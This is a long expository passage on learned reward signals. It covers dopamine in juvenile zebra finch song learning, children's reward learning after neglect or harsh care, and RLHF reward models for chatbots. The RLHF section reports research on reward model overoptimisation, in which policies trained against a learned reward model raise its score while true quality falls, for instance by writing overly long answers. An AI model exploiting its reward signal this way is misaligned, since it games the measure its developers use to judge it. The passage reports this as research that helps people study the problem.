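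Dopamine also predicted how the song would change next. Within blocks of 150 renditions, Kasdin and colleagues found the direction of acoustic change associated with the most dopamine. Over the next 600 renditions, the song tended to move in that direction, though on average only 15% as far as it moved towards its adult form. Either dopamine accounts for a small part of the change, or 150 renditions give only a rough estimate of the direction.

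### Judging a syllable by its age

Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025), in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, instead measured quality by how mature a syllable sounded for the bird's age. According to Qi's thesis, which contains an earlier account of the work, one neural network reduced a picture of each syllable's sound to 32 numbers, and another used these to estimate the bird's age when he sang it. If a bird sings a syllable at 70 days old and the network estimates 75, the rendition is more mature than expected. The estimates for single renditions varied widely, but on average they rose by about one day for each day the bird aged.

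Across 21 syllables from five young males, dopamine was higher after the renditions that were most mature for the bird's age than after the least mature ones. It was also higher when a rendition sounded much more mature than the one just before it. The relationship held within recording sessions of a few minutes, so it was not caused by dopamine and song both changing over the weeks.

Both studies judged a rendition by its similarity to the bird's own later song, and neither relied mainly on comparison with the tutor's song. If dopamine rose arbitrarily after certain versions of a syllable, and the bird then sang those versions more often, they would make up his adult song. Dopamine would then appear to have tracked quality even if the bird had no standard to judge by.

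One result from Kasdin and colleagues helps with this problem. They found three syllables in which a bird was just starting to include an element of his tutor's version. On a day when about half of his renditions contained the element, dopamine was higher after those that did. However, the birds went on to adopt all three elements, so the result only partly solves the problem. The evidence would be stronger if dopamine also rose when a bird happened to sing an element of the tutor's song that he never adopted.

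### Blocking the signal

To find out whether learning depends on dopamine, Qi infused drugs into the birds' song basal ganglia for a single day and compared that day's progress with the previous day's. A drug that silences neurons stopped the daily rise in the song's estimated age almost completely. Another drug, which blocks one of the main types of dopamine receptor, greatly reduced the rise. Neither drug significantly reduced how much the birds sang or detectably changed the standard acoustic features of their syllables.

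Qi also describes earlier experiments in which Hisey and colleagues destroyed the dopamine neurons that project to this region in young males. The birds' songs then failed to become more like the tutor's. They compared the birds' songs with the tutor's, so their result does not depend on defining quality by the bird's own later song.

A signal can be necessary for learning without reflecting how good the song was. Qi and colleagues found an example in acetylcholine, another chemical messenger. Blocking its action in the same region also impaired song learning, but its level did not track song quality. It seems to help raise dopamine whenever the bird sings, well or badly. Dopamine is a stronger candidate for an evaluation because it both tracks song quality and is necessary for learning.

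A drug that lasts all day removes the signal from good and bad attempts alike. A more exact test would change dopamine after some renditions and not others. Researchers have done this in adults, where activating the dopamine fibres after high-pitched renditions of a syllable led the birds to sing it higher. Kasdin and colleagues say an equivalent test is still needed in young birds before we can conclude that dopamine guides their learning. Schreiner, Brudner and colleagues (2026), in *A synaptic locus of song learning*, came closer by briefly raising activity in the basal ganglia, which sped up learning for a short time and changed the birds' songs persistently. But they manipulated the mechanism that changes the song, which may be separate from the standard the bird compares it with.

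### How a bird might build his standard

None of these experiments explains where R comes from. *Correctness is its own reward* (Gong et al., 2026) proposes that a single circuit in the hearing areas of the brain both memorises the tutor's song and detects mistakes.

In their model, this circuit receives sound from the ears and timing cues from a region that controls singing. While the young bird listens to his tutor, the connections in the circuit change so that each timing cue cancels the activity usually produced by the sound that comes with it. For example, if one moment of the tutor's song normally produces activity of 3 in one group of cells and 1 in another, the circuit learns to subtract 3 and 1 at that moment. When the bird later sings, the same cues trigger the same subtractions. If he matches the tutor, almost nothing is left over. If his own sound produces 2 and 2, the remainders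 are −1 and 1, which signal a mistake.

Any activity the circuit fails to cancel serves as the error signal, so the bird doesn't need anyone to score his singing. In the simulations, the circuit first became more sensitive to deviations in general. The sound that produced the least activity then shifted gradually from silence to the tutor's song.

Gong and colleagues compared four versions of the circuit with recordings from adult finches. They recorded 397 neurons while playing noise over half of the renditions of a syllable, and 161 neurons before and after deafening the birds. The recordings best matched the version in which learning changes the connections between excitatory and inhibitory cells in both directions. They then gave the error signal as a negative reward to a simple simulated singer, which learned to produce all the syllables of a real finch's song in under 2,500 trials.

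The paper's two reviewers at the journal *eLife* liked the idea but had reservations. One said that a good fit does not explain why both kinds of connection have to change, and asked for simulations in which only one kind does. This reviewer also noted that the circuit produces a detailed pattern of errors but the simulated singer uses only its average, so it is unclear what the detail is for. The reviewer thought the singer shows only that the signal is good enough to learn from, and should not count as a model of how finches learn. The other reviewer found the account of the learning rule confusing and said that self-guided reinforcement learning is not new. They reviewed the unrevised version.

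Another difficulty is that the recordings come from adults, while the theory is about young birds listening to a tutor. The theory also requires timing cues that stay in time with the tutor's song before the young bird can sing it. Gong and colleagues support this assumption with evidence that some neurons in the singing region of young finches respond to the tutor's song, and their circuit still worked when the cues were irregular at first. But nobody has yet observed such a circuit forming while a young bird listens.

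### How much of the model a bird needs

Even if a finch's standard comes from listening, more listening can lead to a less complete copy. In 1999, Ofer Tchernichovski and colleagues let young males peck a key to hear a recorded song, and limited how often each bird could hear it. Forty playbacks a day, about 30 seconds of song, were enough for a fairly complete copy. Birds that heard the song more often copied it less completely.

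The harm from extra playbacks has no parallel in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulation, where more feedback always made the internal reward model more accurate. A recording is the same every time, so extra playbacks have no noise to average out. That could explain why they don't help, but not why they do harm. Tchernichovski and colleagues suggested that hearing a song too often may inhibit imitation, which might help keep the songs of different males distinct.

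The experiment measured the birds' songs, not their memories. Birds that heard many playbacks may have stored a less accurate standard, or they may have stored an accurate one and not followed it closely. Recording dopamine could help distinguish these possibilities, because if the standard is accurate, dopamine should still rise whenever one of these birds happens to sing a closer match.

### Well-timed responses from a female

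Female zebra finches do not sing, but they react to males who do. In 2019, Samantha Carouso-Peck and Michael Goldstein tested whether these reactions affect learning. In each pair of young brothers, one male saw videos of a female fluffing up her feathers in response to his own immature song. The other saw the videos at the same moments, regardless of what he was doing. The males whose own singing triggered the videos grew up to copy their tutor's song more accurately than their brothers did.

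As with the babies, the amount of social attention was the same and only its timing differed. The video contained no song to imitate, so it must have helped in some other way, perhaps by rewarding particular sounds or by making the bird more attentive while he practised. We cannot tell from the final songs alone whether the video improved his internal standard or only helped him to reach it. Still, the result qualifies the idea that finches learn without any coaching, because they learn better in responsive company even though they can practise alone.

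### When an adult sings to a female

Adult males also seem to judge their songs differently when a female is present. In *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023) played distorting sounds over half the renditions of a syllable, first while the male sang alone and then while he sang to a female. The gap between dopamine responses to distorted and undistorted renditions averaged 7.4 on their scale when he was alone and 3.4 when he was courting.

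During courtship, the female's calls raised dopamine in the male's Area X. The average rise was 4.5 on a similar scale if she called while he was singing, compared with 1.9 if she called while he was silent. Recorded calls and knocking sounds had no reliable effect during his song. Her call produced a different response in the same region as the male's evaluation of his own singing, but did not restore that evaluation.

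Like Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner, the finch's brain seems to switch between internal and social reward, but only partially, since the response to his own mistakes shrinks but doesn't disappear. The comparison is limited because these males were adults and the female was a potential mate, not a caregiver. Roeser and colleagues also left open whether dopamine from her calls changes how the male later sings to her. If it does not, her calls are rewarding but teach him nothing about his song.

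### Whether the bird stores a standard

A dopamine response that varies with song quality shows that the brain has computed something related to quality, but not that the bird compares his song with a memory of his tutor's. He might instead compare each sound with the one he was trying to make, in which case dopamine would fall after any slip. Experiments with noise cannot distinguish these explanations because noise resembles neither the sound the bird intended nor his tutor's song.

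Natural practice is more informative. Kasdin and colleagues looked at moments when a syllable that had been changing in one direction abruptly began changing in another. At these moments, dopamine was higher for renditions that went further in the new direction, but had no clear relation to the old direction. A bird that compared each rendition only with his recent habits would have no reason to favour a direction he had barely begun to take. This suggests that the birds have a goal beyond their current song, although it does not show that the goal is the tutor's song.

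Other evidence does involve the tutor directly. Achiro, Shen and Bottjer (2017), in *Neural activity in cortico-basal ganglia circuits of juvenile songbirds encodes performance*, recorded neurons in another song region, LMAN, while young finches sang. Some neurons' firing correlated with how closely the bird's syllables matched the tutor's. But LMAN also helps to produce the variations in a young bird's song, so its neurons might fire differently during good renditions because they help produce them. Qi cites experiments in which LMAN neurons did not react to distorted sound, which supports this explanation.

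Dopamine also has functions other than grading song. A zebra finch repeats a fixed sequence of syllables called a motif. In Xiao and Roberts's *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* (2026), an analysis of 7,029 motifs from five young males shows that the dopamine peak moved from the end of the motif towards its start as the birds matured. Temporal-difference learning can explain this shift, because a learner's prediction errors move to the earliest cue that predicts an outcome. But a peak at the start cannot be a grade for the motif, because the bird has not sung it yet.

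Xiao and Roberts then used light to suppress dopamine release in Area X of adult birds for a tenth of a second at a time. The song deteriorated in 7 of 10 birds when the light came near the start or end of the motif, but in only 1 of 7 when it came in the middle. The damage often worsened after the experiment stopped, and some birds lost nearly all the syllables they had learned. If an intact standard had still been guiding these birds, they would probably have repaired their songs. The treatment may have damaged the standard, or adults may no longer be able to use it to rebuild a deteriorated song.

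A direct test would vary the birds' memory of a tutor's song while keeping the sound they hear the same. An experimenter could raise pairs of brothers with different tutors, then alter what each bird hears as he practises so that a syllable sounds closer to one tutor's version and further from the other's. The same alteration should raise dopamine in one brother and lower it in the other if dopamine depends on a stored standard, but lower it in both if dopamine responds only to slips.

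### From birdsong to speech

Finches and children both learn to vocalise by imitating others and need to hear themselves to do it. Kasdin and colleagues note that birds and mammals share the circuit between the midbrain and the basal ganglia, and they expect a similar mechanism to play a part in human speech and music. John Pearson, who worked on Qi and colleagues' study, makes a more modest claim. In Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice* (2025), he describes the bird as a way to learn about general principles.

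Song learning in finches suggests how children can learn to talk in cultures where adults do not address babies directly. A child who overhears speech could remember how words sound and score her own attempts against that memory, without anyone's approval. Responsive adults might then speed up her learning, as the videos seem to have done for the finches.

This explanation works better for pronunciation than for grammar. A zebra finch learns a single song and can compare every attempt with the same model. A child can do that with the sound of "milk", but she will soon produce sentences she has never heard. To judge a new sentence, she needs a rule that covers it, and even an accurate memory of particular sounds cannot supply one.

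## Neglect, harsh care and children's reward learning

Nearly all the learners described so far had an attentive caregiver or a good model to copy. Some children get very little response from adults, and others get harsh or unpredictable care. These children may miss particular lessons, for instance that a tidy floor is good. Poor care would do more serious harm if it also weakened their response to rewards in general, because they would then learn less from good feedback later.

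### How researchers measure reward learning

In a typical task, a child chooses repeatedly between two pictures and has to learn which is better. One wins points 80% of the time and the other 20%. Researchers can count how often she picks the better picture, or fit a model to her choices. Bolenz, Reiter and Eppinger (2017) explain the usual model in *Developmental Changes in Learning*. In a task like this, it works like Rescorla and Wagner's formula. After each result, the child moves Q, her expectation for a picture, part of the way towards that result, and the learning rate α sets how far.

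A second number, β, describes how closely her choices follow her expectations. She picks picture A over picture B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(Q_A − Q_B))). Suppose she has correctly learned that the pictures are worth 0.8 and 0.2. She will pick the better one 95% of the time if β is 5, but only 65% of the time if β is 1. A low score can therefore mean either that she learns slowly or that she knows which picture is better but often picks the other one.

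Other studies use electrodes on the scalp to record the brain's electrical activity. The reward positivity is a change in this activity after a person learns that they have won something. Researchers usually interpret a larger change as a stronger response to reward.

In all these tasks, the experimenter decides what counts as success and supplies the reward. The tasks measure how a child responds to reward, not whether her internal reward model is accurate when nobody else is judging.

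### A mixed record

*How adverse childhood experiences get under the skin* (Ruge, Ehlers and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 43 articles on reward learning in people who had experienced abuse, neglect, institutional care or other adversity. Of the 28 studies that reported behaviour, 14 found blunted responses to rewarding feedback, such as slower learning or fewer points earned, and 14 found no clear association.

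Half of the 28 studies found a significant effect, whereas only one or two would be expected to by chance if adversity made no difference. Ruge and colleagues conclude that blunted reward learning is a consistent pattern. That is plausible, though journals tend to prefer positive findings, and a study that measures several outcomes has several chances to find one. Counting studies also doesn't measure the size of the effect. The studies used many different tasks, so "blunted" covers several kinds of poor performance.

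Brain imaging gave less consistent results. Ten of 17 studies found weaker activity in people with a history of adversity while they waited for a reward, but several found stronger activity, sometimes in the same regions. *Impact of Early Life Adversity on Reward Processing in Young Adults*, a study that followed people for 25 years, found that those with more early adversity had stronger brain responses when the reward arrived.

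Most of this research compares people who differ in more than the care they received. Poor families face more stress, and parents pass on genes as well as habits. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists spot a subtle pattern in 9-year-olds' brains*, describes a study of 4,830 children in which a genetic tendency towards chronic inflammation was associated with a weaker brain response to the prospect of large rewards compared with small ones. If the same genes also affect how parents behave, a child's inherited weak response to reward could be mistaken for a result of upbringing.

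### Foster care in Bucharest

An experiment in Romania avoids much of this problem. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project recruited 136 children aged 6 to 30 months from the city's six institutions for young children, and randomly assigned half to high-quality foster care. The rest received care as usual, although many later left the institutions too. By about age 12, the foster group had spent an average of 15% of their lives in an institution, compared with 44% for the others.

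In *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*, Sheridan, McLaughlin and colleagues (2018) then tested 90 of these children and 46 who had always lived with families. In a computer game, each child saw a cartoon piñata with 0, 1, 2 or 4 stars on its belly and had to press a key quickly to break it open and collect the stars. A child who responds to reward should hit more piñatas when more stars are at stake.

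Children in the care-as-usual group improved less between 0 and 4 stars than those in the foster group (p = 0.009). The effect was moderate, with a partial η² of about 0.08 calculated from the published statistics. The foster group did about as well as the children who had never lived in an institution. Because the children were randomly assigned to foster care or care as usual, inherited differences are unlikely to explain the gap between those two groups.

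Sheridan and colleagues suggest two explanations. Children in institutions may receive fewer rewards, since adults provide most of a baby's food, closeness and affection. They also get fewer contingent responses, so they have less chance to learn that crying or reaching for something makes an adult act. Foster care changed both, along with much else, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. The children who had stayed in institutions were also worse at picking up a repeating sequence of key presses, which points to a broader difficulty with learning. But that task rewarded correct presses with a smiling face and a pleasant sound, so reward may have affected those results too.

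The piñata game doesn't measure how well children learn what is valuable, because the stars on each piñata already show its value. A child might hit fewer four-star piñatas because she cares less about stars, or because earlier successes had less effect on her.

Foster care did not repair everything, as symptoms of depression were about as common in both groups. *Early neglect may disrupt how the brain fine-tunes itself during adolescence* (Setionago, 2026) also reports lasting differences in the brain activity of children who had spent their earliest years in Romanian orphanages, which foster care had not eliminated.

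### Ordinary parenting and the response to winning

Few children grow up in institutions, so it matters whether milder differences in care have similar effects. *Early parenting is associated with the development of neural reward responsiveness* (2026), by Kaylin Hill's team, used data on 465 children from around Stony Brook, New York. When the children were three, observers rated how their mothers behaved while teaching them simple tasks. At ages 9, 12, 15 and 18, the children played a guessing game for money while researchers recorded their reward positivity.

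The response to winning grew until about 15 and then shrank. According to the journal's peer-review file, it grew faster in children whose mothers had been warm and supportive, and more slowly in those whose mothers had been harsh or intrusive. Stressful events in the first three years had no detectable effect, but few families in this mostly white, middle-class sample had experienced severe stress.

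The estimates suggest that the differences in growth were temporary. This assumes that the team numbered ages 9, 12, 15 and 18 as t = 0 to 3, which fits the estimated peak at about 14. One extra point of negative parenting then changes growth since age 9 by −0.77t + 0.27t², which is about −0.5 at 12 and 15 but +0.1 at 18. For comparison, average growth by 15 was 3.7. The same calculation for positive parenting gives an advantage of about 0.3 at 12 and 15 and none at 18. These figures don't include any difference that already existed at nine.

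The result also depended on how the researchers measured the response. When they subtracted the response to losing from the response to winning, neither kind of parenting predicted how this difference grew. This may be because such differences are less reliable, as Hill argues, or because parenting is related to how the brain responds to both wins and losses. Positive and negative parenting were so strongly correlated (r = −0.61) that neither had a clear effect of its own when the analysis included both of them and stress.

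The team controlled for the mother's history of depression, but not for everything else that parents and children share. Notre Dame's press release, *Study finds positive parenting teaches children how to experience joy* (DeStazio, 2026), makes the stronger claim that children who receive more praise become better at recognising joyful things. However, the team did not assign mothers to be warm or harsh, and the ratings covered support and intrusiveness in general, not praise alone.

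### Fragmented care in rats

Researchers can assign animals to different kinds of care. In *Fragmentation and high entropy of neonatal experience predict adolescent emotional outcome*, Molet, Heins and colleagues (2016) pooled newborn rats from several litters and randomly assigned twelve to each mother, which largely ruled out inheritance as an explanation for differences between the groups. For about a week, some mothers had ordinary cages, while others had a mesh floor, a little bedding and half a paper towel for a nest.

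The mothers in the poor cages gave more fragmented care, though they spent no less time nursing. They licked and groomed their pups for 42 seconds at a time on average, compared with 105 seconds in ordinary cages, and did so almost twice as often. Molet and colleagues also calculated an entropy rate, which is zero if each behaviour always leads to the same next one and rises as the sequence becomes more random. It was 1.81 in the poor cages and 1.61 in the ordinary ones.

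As adolescents, males from the poor cages drank less sugar water than the comparison males, although they drank as much liquid overall. They spent as much time with other rats but played for 31% of that time, compared with 45% for the comparison males. They were no more anxious on standard tests. Molet and colleagues conclude that the pattern of care probably mattered more than its amount.

The poor cages clearly had an effect, but whether fragmentation caused it is less certain. Total licking time was about a quarter lower in the poor cages, and with only about eight mothers per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The mothers and pups were also under stress. Molet and colleagues reply that separating pups from their mothers is stressful too and does not reliably reduce the pups' taste for sugar. But *Sex- and reward-dependent effects of early life scarcity-adversity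 on adolescent behavioral responses* notes in its introduction that mothers short of nesting material also treat their pups more roughly, so harsh treatment is another possible cause. It adds that the effects on the young differ by sex. A stronger test would vary only the timing of care, as Goldstein, King and West did when they told some mothers when to smile at their babies.

An experiment with mice suggests that the effects can be reversible. *Stress-induced plasticity of a CRH/GABA projection disrupts reward behaviors in mice* reports that mice reared in similarly poor conditions grew up with less interest in sugar, tasty food and a sexual cue. Researchers restored their interest by silencing a connection between two brain regions, the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens, so the mice had evidently not lost the ability to respond to reward.

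### A simulated infant with an unreliable caregiver

A child may also behave differently after poor care even though her ability to learn is intact. Zhou, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating variation in infant-caregiver attachment using reinforcement learning*, show how this could happen. Their simulated infant moves along a row of ten squares, with the caregiver always at one end. Squares further from the caregiver offer more reward for exploring but a higher risk of a fright. A frightened infant is distressed until it calms itself or the caregiver comforts it, and longer distress reduces its total reward more. The caregiver can comfort or punish the infant only when they are on the same square.

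Zhou and colleagues simulate infants that all use the same learning method but have different caregivers. One caregiver always comforts the infant, another comforts it on 10% of steps and ignores it on the rest, and a third always punishes it. Infants that are poor at calming themselves learn to explore and come back for comfort if the caregiver is reliable. With the inconsistent caregiver, they also come back, but they stay much longer while they wait for comfort. With the punishing caregiver, they keep away when distressed and explore less to avoid becoming frightened. The researchers compare these patterns to secure, anxious and avoidant attachment, respectively.

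Waiting beside an unreliable caregiver makes sense for an infant that rarely calms itself. If it calms itself on 2% of steps, its distress lasts 50 steps on average when it is alone, but only eight or nine beside a caregiver who comforts it 10% of the time. An infant that calms itself on 20% of steps needs only about five steps alone, so a long walk back to the caregiver is hardly worthwhile. Infants that calmed themselves this easily explored far from the caregiver, whatever its style. In a second experiment, some infants with an inconsistent caregiver hardly left its side. These infants were poor at calming themselves and gave more weight to distress than to exploring.

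In the model by Zhou and colleagues, the programmers fixed in advance how rewarding comfort and exploration are, so the caregiver changes only the infant's policy. A simulated infant that clings to its caregiver has learned where to find comfort, but it values comfort and exploration the same as one that roams. Zhou and colleagues did not fit the model to real children.

### Damage or adaptation

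On the deficit reading, children need responsive care to develop normal reward learning, much as Sheridan and colleagues suggest. On the adaptation reading, which Ruge and colleagues find plausible, a child in an erratic home learns not to change her behaviour every time something good or bad happens. If a father often promises a bedtime story and then forgets, his daughter is right not to hurry to bed when he promises one. She may go on discounting promises at school, even though people there keep them.

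An explanation based on adaptation needs to specify what kind of unreliability the child faced, because it explains very little if any change in learning counts as adaptation to an "unpredictable" home. Bolenz and colleagues explain that a low learning rate suits a world where results vary randomly around a stable average, while a high one suits a world where the average itself changes. If single results vary around a stable average with variance v, a learner's expectations have a variance of v/3 at a learning rate of 0.5 and v/19 at a rate of 0.1. But if the average suddenly changes, a learner with a rate of 0.5 closes 97% of the gap after five results, while one with a rate of 0.1 closes only 41%. A father who forgets at random should therefore make his daughter learn more slowly, while one whose rules change every month should make her learn faster.

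Two findings are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the idea that weaker reward learning is an adaptation to unreliable rewards. Ruge and colleagues found that adversity also tended to go with weaker learned responses to signs of danger, although a child in a violent home would seem to need those responses most. And a rat that drinks less sugar water when it is freely available isn't being cautious about an unreliable reward. On the other hand, the mice that regained their interest in reward are evidence against permanent damage.

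Researchers could distinguish a general learning deficit from an adaptation to random results by giving the same children two tasks, one with random results and one in which the better option keeps changing. Children with a general deficit should do worse than others on both. Children who have adapted should do at least as well as others on the first task and worse only on the second. It would also help to measure the amount and predictability of each child's care separately, since a family can lack one without the other. Later changes in a reliable home would not distinguish the two explanations. A child who recovers might have unlearned an adaptation or made up for missed practice, and a lasting difference could still reflect an early adaptation that became fixed.

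Neither reading establishes whether children with blunted responses come to value the wrong things. How quickly a girl learns where her toys belong, or how strongly she responds to reward, doesn't determine whether she ends up with the right idea.

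## Human ratings and the reward models of language models

Companies that make chatbots also use learned reward models, which they train on human ratings in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These models are much easier to study than a child's reward model because the companies' researchers can use them to score any answer.

### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF starts with a language model that has already practised on examples of good answers. It writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict such choices. It reads a question and an answer and produces a single score, r. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use the standard formula for turning scores into predictions, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

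P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose a father asks a chatbot how to get his daughter to tidy up. Answer A suggests labelling the toy boxes with pictures, and answer B suggests taking toys away. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, it predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. The penalty in training is log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which is 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if she chooses B. To reduce the penalty, training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's. The size of the change is proportional to the probability the reward model gave the rejected answer, so the scores move almost three times as far if the rater makes the less expected choice, B (0.73), than if she chooses A (0.27).

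The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it. The raters never state how much better A is, so the difference is estimated from how often they disagree. If three raters in four choose A, the best-fitting difference is log 3, or about 1.1.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The language model is now the policy. According to Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, training maximises, on average over the questions,

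average score − λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the current policy and π_ref the one it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are, and λ sets how strongly training holds the policy back. A simpler alternative, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy unchanged. The language model writes n answers, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

### How raters differ from a caregiver

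Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner also turned feedback into a network that could supply rewards when nobody was there. In RLHF, though, the feedback comes from many strangers who want different things. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a short answer and 40% a long one. The reward model will score the short answer about 0.4 higher, which is right for the average rater but wrong for the 40% who prefer the long one. A policy that maximizes this score will always answer briefly.

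Raters also don't know the learner, which can be an advantage. The father who praised only improvement could teach his daughter to prefer the bed to the boxes, but he would have chosen the boxes if he had compared the two side by side.

A child keeps her reward model, but the reward model in RLHF is usually a separate network that the chatbot doesn't use after training. The trained chatbot is like Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's frozen learners, which kept their policy and stopped learning. An inaccurate reward model therefore harms the chatbot during training.

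### How many comparisons are enough

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a simulated rater to study the effect of more feedback, because human ratings are expensive. A large "gold" reward model replaced the human raters and always chose the answer it scored higher. Smaller reward models learned from up to 90,000 of these comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, they all improved with more comparisons, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones did not.

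Gao and colleagues then optimised answers against these reward models. The learned score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern they call overoptimisation. With d = √KL, the gain in gold score followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes how quickly answers improve at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Halving β would double both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. Larger reward models had a lower β.

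Noise alone cannot explain the fall. If a learned score is the true quality plus random error, and both vary equally, then on average half of any rise in the score is real and half is error. Choosing answers with higher scores still improves quality, though by less than the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues prove this for normally distributed quality and error. They attribute the fall mainly to poor coverage. As training continues, the policy produces answers unlike those in the comparisons. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may go on rewarding length after it has stopped being useful. They had seen policies write very long answers for this reason.

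Fresh comparisons of the policy's latest answers should therefore help. By the second formula, splitting the same distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd·log k to the gain. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also fits methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, so leaving out the reward model does not solve the problem.

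Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model compared 300 pairs of answers to each of up to 1,000 questions. They trained reward models on M comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, and used each one to choose among up to 8,192 answers to new questions. The largest gain in gold score grew roughly as √log M.

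This growth is very slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M from about 2.5 to 3.6. If the curve continued, another improvement of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well as √log M, and on that curve the same improvement would take 150 million comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues explain the slow growth by comparing training to picking the best of many random draws. Comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 answers and almost 500,000 for 1,000. But if quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 answers is typically 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 only 3.2. Their theory also implies that the safe distance from the starting policy, measured by KL, grows only with log M.

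In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grid world, by contrast, the error fell tenfold with each doubling of the feedback. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The grid has one simple goal that a network can learn almost perfectly, whereas for a language model there is always a slightly better answer to find.

### When raters disagree

Human raters disagree with one another, whereas a gold model that always picks the higher score is consistent. Suppose each comparison has a right answer and each rater independently gets a share e of comparisons wrong. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a = (1 − e)² + e², so (1 − 2e)² = 2a − 1. By the earlier result, a learner needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many verdicts. This factor equals 1/(2a − 1), so we can calculate it from how often raters agree, without knowing the right answers.

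| How often two raters agree (a) | Share each gets wrong (e) | Verdicts needed, compared with no errors | Best possible match with one rater's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 100% |
| 90% | 5% | 1.25 | 95% |
| 80% | 11% | 1.7 | 89% |
| 70% | 18% | 2.5 | 82% |
| 60% | 28% | 5 | 72% |

The last column affects how we should read test scores. If raters agree 70% of the time, even a perfect reward model would match a single rater's verdicts only 82% of the time. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. The model matched the votes on 79% of new pairs, but we can't tell how many of the mismatches were the model's mistakes and how many were the voters'.

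Aouad and colleagues also repeated their experiment with noisy comparisons, in which 33.6% of the verdicts differed from the noise-free ones. The gain still grew roughly in line with √log M, though the fit was slightly looser. They drew the noisy verdicts from the Bradley–Terry formula, so most mistakes were between answers of nearly equal quality. If two scores differ by 0.2, the simulated rater picks the worse answer 45% of the time, but if they differ by 3, only 5% of the time. This noise does less harm than a rater who is equally careless about every pair would.

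High agreement does not guarantee accuracy, since two raters who both like long answers will agree about them. The calculation in the table would count this shared bias as skill.

### Testing reward models

Malik and colleagues' benchmark, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 questions, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. For most questions, a reward model must score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25%. Five of the six parts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as avoiding the letter "u"), mathematics, safety and staying on topic. The sixth has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether a reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives right answers, such as red and green, similar scores.

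The best reward model in Malik and colleagues' June 2025 results scored 84.1 on average, but only 66.3 on precise instructions. In *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), six small public reward models scored between 51 and 73. Another benchmark, RM-Bench, tests whether reward models detect subtle errors in content and whether a more polished style biases their scores (*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, 2026).

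Benchmark scores predict a reward model's performance better for some uses than for others. When Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers, the models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. The scores were less predictive when the researchers used 17 reward models to train policies. Low-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 69 produced similarly good ones. Some high-scoring reward models produced poor policies because the reward model and the policy started from different language models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had reported that, among the top reward models on the first RewardBench, higher scores were associated with worse policies.

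### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Part of the explanation is that ranking accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose the girl's reward model reproduces her father's values exactly, with 6 for the boxes, 5 for under the bed and 0 for the floor. If she uses the boxes half the time and the floor half the time, her rewards have a variance of 9. If she alternates between the boxes and the bed, the variance is only 0.25. Her reward model is equally accurate either way, but in the second case her rewards hardly differ, so they push her only weakly towards the boxes.

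Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. If V is the average variance of the rewards for the answers a policy gives at the start of training, the time needed for a given improvement is at least on the order of V^(−1/3). When the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow. In a simplified setting, training can be fast with a reward model that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly, as long as it scores one excellent answer far above the rest. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't really solve the problem, since engineers commonly rescale rewards anyway.

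In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a small language model with several reward models, again using a gold model in place of people. One reward model kept the gold model's ranking but moved the scores closer together. It was perfectly accurate, but training with it raised the gold score more slowly than training with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. After one pass through the training questions, the rise in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but slow to raise the gold score.

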